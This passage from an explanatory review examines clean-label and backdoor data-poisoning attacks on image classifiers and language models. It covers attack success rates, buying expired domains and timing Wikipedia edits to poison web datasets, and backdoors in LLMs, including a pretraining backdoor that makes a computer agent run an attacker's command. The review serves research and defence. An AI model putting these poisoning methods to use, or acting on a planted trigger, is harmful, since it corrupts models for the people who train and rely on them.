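A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned aeroplane images among the 50,000 training images classified 95.72% of triggered images from the other nine classes as aeroplanes. Doubling the strength of the trigger at test time raised this to 99.99%. With a single poisoned image and the doubled trigger, the rate was 99.15%. Making the poisons took less than a tenth of a second.

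The formula explains only part of this success. In stripes one pixel wide, half of the neighbouring pairs of pixels have opposite values, and the same is true on average of random noise with values of 1 and −1. Both therefore score about half as high as the checkerboard. But vertical stripes succeeded 84.01% of the time and horizontal stripes 58.44%, compared with 4.15% for the noise. The attack evidently requires a regular pattern as well as sharp contrast, which would make sense because convolutional filters detect the same feature everywhere in an image.

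The trigger requires no data, but the attacker still needs images of the intended class to add it to. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack used 600 poisons, almost half of a class. With randomly chosen images, it succeeded only 0.08% of the time because the images' own texture hid the pattern. Choosing the smoothest images raised the rate to 57.33%. In a revised version of the paper, with a bound of 16 and random images, the attack succeeded 79–88% of the time, depending on the intended class.

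The attacker also depends on the victim keeping the pixels intact. A moderate blur reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.67%, and shrinking a scraped photograph would probably have a similar effect. A coarser checkerboard with blocks of 2 × 2 pixels still worked after the blur, but the attacker needed 100 poisons instead of 20.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Yang and colleagues compare Checkerboard with nine other clean-label attacks. They don't include the Hidden Trigger attack, so the only results for it at such small budgets come from the guided-diffusion experiments. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 success rates from their comparison. SIG is an older attack that also adds a fixed pattern to the training images.

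| Attack | Trigger in training images | 20 poisons, bound of 10 | 500 poisons, published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent backdoor | Yes | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| SIG | Yes | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Narcissus | Yes | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | No | 0.70% | 61.3% |
| Checkerboard | Yes | 95.72% | 100% |

The 20-poison test shows which attack still works when an attacker can place only a few faint poisons. The attacks that needed a surrogate also had the advantage of one with the victim's architecture. But Sleeper Agent was tested far outside its usual range. It already does poorly with 50 poisons at a bound of 16, so a rate near zero with fewer and fainter poisons is unsurprising.

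The Sleeper Agent figures also come from a single pair of classes, with cars as the source class and aeroplanes as the intended class. The attack may have reached only 61.3% with 500 poisons, well below the average originally reported, because this pair was unfavourable.

The same study's results for Narcissus are harder to accept. The attack succeeded 11.42% of the time on CIFAR-100 with 50 poisons, or 33.55% with the trigger at double strength. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 50 poisons are 10% of a class. Zeng and colleagues reached 85.81% on TinyImageNet with the same number of poisons and the same share of a class. The datasets differ, and the perturbation settings may too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Narcissus can do better than it did in the rerun.

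Checkerboard's main advantage is at very small budgets. With 500 poisons, its lead over the best of the other attacks almost disappears. SIG reaches 92.5%, and four attacks not in the table exceed 90%. The perturbations differ between attacks in this test, so the researchers present it as a reference, not a ranking.

More fundamentally, the attacks have different tasks. Checkerboard and Narcissus train the network on images that contain the trigger and carry the label that the trigger should produce. Sleeper Agent has a harder task because it must make the network respond to a patch that never appears in training, and Souri and colleagues stress that its poisons can be adapted to any patch. Its task is easier in another respect, because it only has to redirect images from one source class, while the other two attacks redirect images from every class.

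The choice of trigger also affects who could use the attack. A patch can be a sticker, but adding a pattern that alternates at every pixel requires direct access to the image file. Someone with that access might be able to fool the model with an adversarial example instead, without poisoning. With Checkerboard, though, they would not need to know anything about the model.

### The triggerless goal

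Narcissus and Checkerboard work only if the attacker can alter the test image. The later attacks that leave the test image unaltered improve on Gradient Matching but keep its central step. Both the 2023 sharpness-aware version by He and colleagues and guided diffusion still align the poisons' gradients with the target's.

Souri and colleagues called gradient alignment the "current gold standard" in 2024. Xu and colleagues in 2025 and Han and colleagues in 2026 still used the original attack to test the vulnerability of networks trained from scratch. Its continued use doesn't prove that it is the strongest attack available. Guided diffusion beat it in every test at small budgets, but neither later study included guided diffusion, so the evidence for guided diffusion's advantage comes from its developers' own experiments.

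## Could such attacks reach the data that today's large models are trained on?

Experiments on clean-label poisoning usually start with the poisons already in the training set, exactly as the attacker made them. To poison data collected from the web, an attacker must first get altered images into the dataset. The alterations must then survive any processing of the images, and the attack must work on a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images instead of 50,000 labeled ones. Researchers have shown that getting data into a training set can be cheap, but there is much less evidence about whether the alterations survive processing and whether the attacks work at that scale.

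### Buying expired domains

The largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, contains five billion addresses, each with a caption, but leaves out the images because they would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after its makers compiled the list.

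*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this delay. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner decides what picture appears at each old address, while the caption in the dataset stays the same. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address.

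In 2022 they checked every domain in ten datasets to see which were for sale. The last column of the table shows the share of each dataset that $1,000 buys, multiplied by the dataset's size.

| Dataset | Images, in millions | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Images that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
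| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M. Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent poison at least 0.05% of the training images in their standard ImageNet experiments, and all three attacks typically poison 1% in their smaller experiments. But 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 41,000 images, more than 60 times the roughly 640 that make up 0.05% of ImageNet. Whether $60 is enough therefore depends on whether the share or the number of poisons matters.

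The attacker also can't choose the captions. Clean-label poisons have to show the intended class, so only addresses whose captions mention that class are useful. For their test, Carlini and colleagues picked ten ImageNet classes that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. An attacker interested in a rare object might find only a few such captions.

People still download these datasets. The researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, but served no images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

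Text datasets can be attacked in a different way, through Wikipedia. Many language datasets include it, usually from the official snapshots rather than the live site. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article and make a malicious edit just before. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but about a third of reversions take more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, though they expect bans and rate limits to keep the real figure lower.

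### What the LAION test shows

Carlini and colleagues also replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model was a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. For each of ten classes, they replaced 1,000 images that had a caption such as "apple" with copies of one unrelated picture. The trained model assigned that picture to the intended class in six of the ten cases. In a second test, they placed ten harmless pictures under captions marked as unsafe, which caused a safety filter to flag nine of them.

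Poisoning only 0.00025% of the dataset was enough for each picture, but these poisons are not clean-label. They repeat a picture of something else 1,000 times with the caption "apple". Gradient Matching's attacker may not use mislabeled images like these, such as an otter labeled "Labrador". The test shows that a tiny share of a web-scale dataset can change a model's output, but not that faintly perturbed photographs of apples would do the same.

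Later papers don't always make this difference clear. Han and colleagues cite the 0.01% figure as evidence that clean-label attacks are practical at scale, although their own 2026 experiments use CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

An attacker on the open web may not need clean labels. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody inspects the images in an uncurated dataset, so poisons don't have to fool a human. A clean-label attack is worth the extra effort only if someone, or an automatic filter, compares images with their captions.

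### Hashes, and signs of real attacks

The simplest defense against split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image along with its address. A hash is a short code that changes if any bit of the file changes, so the download program can discard any image whose hash doesn't match the published one. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download program, but users have to switch it on.

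Checking hashes also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the rest. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, so it would keep more of these images. But it could also accept the small changes a clean-label attacker makes, and Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can fool perceptual hashes anyway.

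Neither kind of hash helps if the poison was online before the dataset's makers collected it, because the published hash is then computed from the poisoned file. An attacker who posts perturbed photographs doesn't need to buy an expired domain, but can't be sure that a scraper will collect them.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used their attack, by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC3M, they compared images by visual similarity and found one such domain, owned by a domain trader who returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, using downloads up to August 2022. The search could not have caught an attacker who owned the website from the start. For LAION-400M, they also counted an image as changed only if its CLIP features had shifted noticeably, so they could have missed faint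 perturbations.

### Resizing and compression

Web photographs are often larger than the images a network trains on, so the victim shrinks them. If shrinking replaces each block of 4 × 4 pixels with its average, a perturbation that randomly changes each pixel value by +16 or −16 typically shrinks to about 4. A perturbation that is constant within each block is unchanged. An attacker who knows the final size can avoid this weakening by optimizing the poisons at that size. The attacker can also differentiate through the resizing, as Gradient Matching does with crops and shifts.

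JPEG compression is harder to plan for because it removes some parts of a perturbation and exaggerates others. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. Suppose the step for a fine pattern is 40. A perturbation that raises the pattern's strength from 5 to 15 disappears, because both values round to 0. A perturbation that raises it from 15 to 25 becomes four times as large, because 15 rounds to 0 and 25 rounds to 40.

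*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) observed this effect on poisons for textual inversion, a technique that teaches an image generator a new concept from a few pictures. Before compression, the changes to pixel values clustered around two values. After strong compression (JPEG quality 25), they followed a single bell-shaped curve, as random errors would. The study also found that poison perturbations tend to be fine patterns, which JPEG removes first.

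Geiping and colleagues measured how well Gradient Matching survives crops, shifts and flips. For compression, the available measurements concern related attacks:

| Study | What it compressed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) | Images altered to fool a finished classifier | Accuracy recovered substantially for changes of 1 pixel level, but not enough for changes of 5 or 10 |
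| *Shadowcast* (2024) | Poisoned training images for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures | The attack remained effective in three of four tasks |
| *DP^2-VL* (2026) | Private photographs, poisoned to protect them from models that someone fine-tunes on them | Part of the effect survived; quality 50 weakened it more than quality 75 |

The perturbation bounds of 8 to 25.5 in the three clean-label attacks are closer to the larger changes in the 2016 study, which suggests that compression alone might not stop these attacks. But an adversarial example only has to push one image across a decision boundary, whereas Gradient Matching poisons have to combine to produce a particular gradient. The two newer studies do test poisons, but on existing models adapted with a small dataset, not on networks trained from scratch.

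An attacker who expects compression can account for it while making the poisons. *Shadowcast* did this with a smooth approximation of JPEG, because JPEG's rounding step has no useful derivative. Preparing for JPEG might help Gradient Matching less than preparing for crops and flips did, because JPEG discards information rather than mostly moving it, as crops and flips do.

### Deduplication and caption filters

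Dataset makers often filter out identical and nearly identical images. If the attacker perturbs a copy of a photograph already in the dataset, the filter may keep the original and drop the poison, but it has nothing to match if the attacker starts from new photographs. Clean-label poisons are more likely to survive this filter than the poisons in the LAION test, because each starts from a different photograph. The filter would reduce 1,000 copies of one picture to one.

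A caption filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each picture fits its text, and drops the pairs with low scores. LAION-400M was filtered this way. A photograph of a Labrador with a Labrador caption should still score well after a faint perturbation, so Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent poisons would probably pass. Bullseye Polytope poisons are more likely to be dropped, because the attack moves the features of a ship picture toward those of a frog picture. If CLIP's features shift in a similar way, the picture will score lower with the caption "ship".

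The filter only helps if it runs on the images the victim downloads. LAION-400M's makers ran theirs before publishing the list, so it misses any image that someone swaps in afterwards unless the victim filters again.

### Gradient matching with words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can only swap one token for another, which may change the gradient a great deal. With a vocabulary of 49,136, there are $49{,}136^{256}$ possible texts of 256 tokens, far too many to search.

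To align a text's gradient with that of a secret sequence, *Winter Soldier* optimizes a probability distribution over tokens, as described earlier. If $\pi_i$ lists the probability of each token at position $i$, and the matrix $W_E$ holds the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens, the model receives the blend

$$e_i = W_E\,\pi_i$$

which changes smoothly with the probabilities. Drawing actual tokens at the end can lose some of the alignment, because the model reads whole tokens during training, not blends.

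The secret is a long prompt and a short response, both made of random tokens. Neither appears in the training data. The researchers wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained on it, so the response is harmless. In the main test, they planted four secrets, each with a one-token response, in a model with 360 million parameters. The poisons were 0.003% of the training tokens, about 150,000 of 5 billion.

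They measured success by checking whether each response token was among the model's $\ell$ most likely guesses. A model that had never seen the poisons would include a random token with probability $\ell/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The chance that it would include at least $k$ of $n$ secret tokens is therefore approximately

$$\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{\ell}{V}\right)^{k}$$

This chance was as low as $10^{-14}$ in the main test, about the value the formula gives if all four responses are among the top 20 guesses. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 20 secret tokens, it was $1.09\times10^{-55}$, the value the formula gives if 17 of the 20 tokens are among the top 19 guesses.

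Such small probabilities are very strong evidence that the model trained on the dataset, but they don't show that the attacker controls what the model writes. A token ranked nineteenth will rarely appear in the output. Inserting the secret directly into the training data also worked better than hiding it.

The same formula applies to the transfer results. When the victim had 135 million parameters, the p-values for surrogates with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters were $8\times10^{-4}$, $2\times10^{-7}$ and $3\times10^{-11}$. With four secrets and the top ten guesses, these correspond to one, two and three successes. A difference of one secret at each step is weak evidence that larger surrogates make better poisons, though they may well do so.

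The poisons in *Winter Soldier* are strings of mostly unrelated words, and a standard quality filter rated every one of them as low quality. Image attacks limit the perturbation so that a poison stays close to an ordinary photograph, but *Winter Soldier* has no equivalent limit for text. The attack does keep the secret out of the training data, as Sleeper Agent does with its patch. The researchers also assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They leave to future work whether the secret survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant.

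Clean-label attacks on text classifiers can use natural-looking text, but that text contains the trigger. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) inserted sentences such as "I watched this movie" into correctly labeled reviews. They improved the attack by choosing reviews that were hard for a surrogate model to classify, which makes the victim model more likely to rely on the trigger. Sleeper Agent's choice of images with large gradients has a similar effect. But Kirci and Gursoy's largest training set had 22,500 texts, which is tiny compared with a language model's training data.

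### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one kind of backdoor doesn't get harder to plant as the training dataset grows, because the attacker doesn't need a fixed share of the data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

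The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The number of poisons also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers trained an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful questions that contained a trigger.

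All these poisons contain the trigger openly, next to the behavior it should produce, so the finding doesn't show that hidden-trigger or triggerless attacks scale in the same way. Clean text never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor. In a triggerless image attack, correctly labeled otters contradict the attacker's goal, and a larger dataset may contain more of them, which is a reason to expect these attacks to scale differently. Sleeper Agent is somewhere in between, because clean images never contain its patch, but its poisons don't either.

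Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, but they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor through a complete training process. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a model working as a computer agent would run an attacker's command when its input contained a trigger, then trained only on clean data afterwards. With their more effective trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest, with 0.6 billion. The trigger and the command are plainly visible in these poisons too.

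For images, the closest thing to a test of scale is comparing results on CIFAR-10 with those on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images. With roughly the same number of poisons and the same perturbation bound on both, Gradient Matching succeeded at least as often on ImageNet, while in Souri and colleagues' tests Sleeper Agent succeeded about half as often.

Gradient Matching used a similar number of poisons on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the attacker had two advantages on ImageNet. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values to adjust as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the poisons made up about half of the intended class instead of a tenth. LAION-400M is over 300 times larger than ImageNet and has captions instead of classes, so neither result is much help in estimating how many perturbed photographs an attacker would need there.
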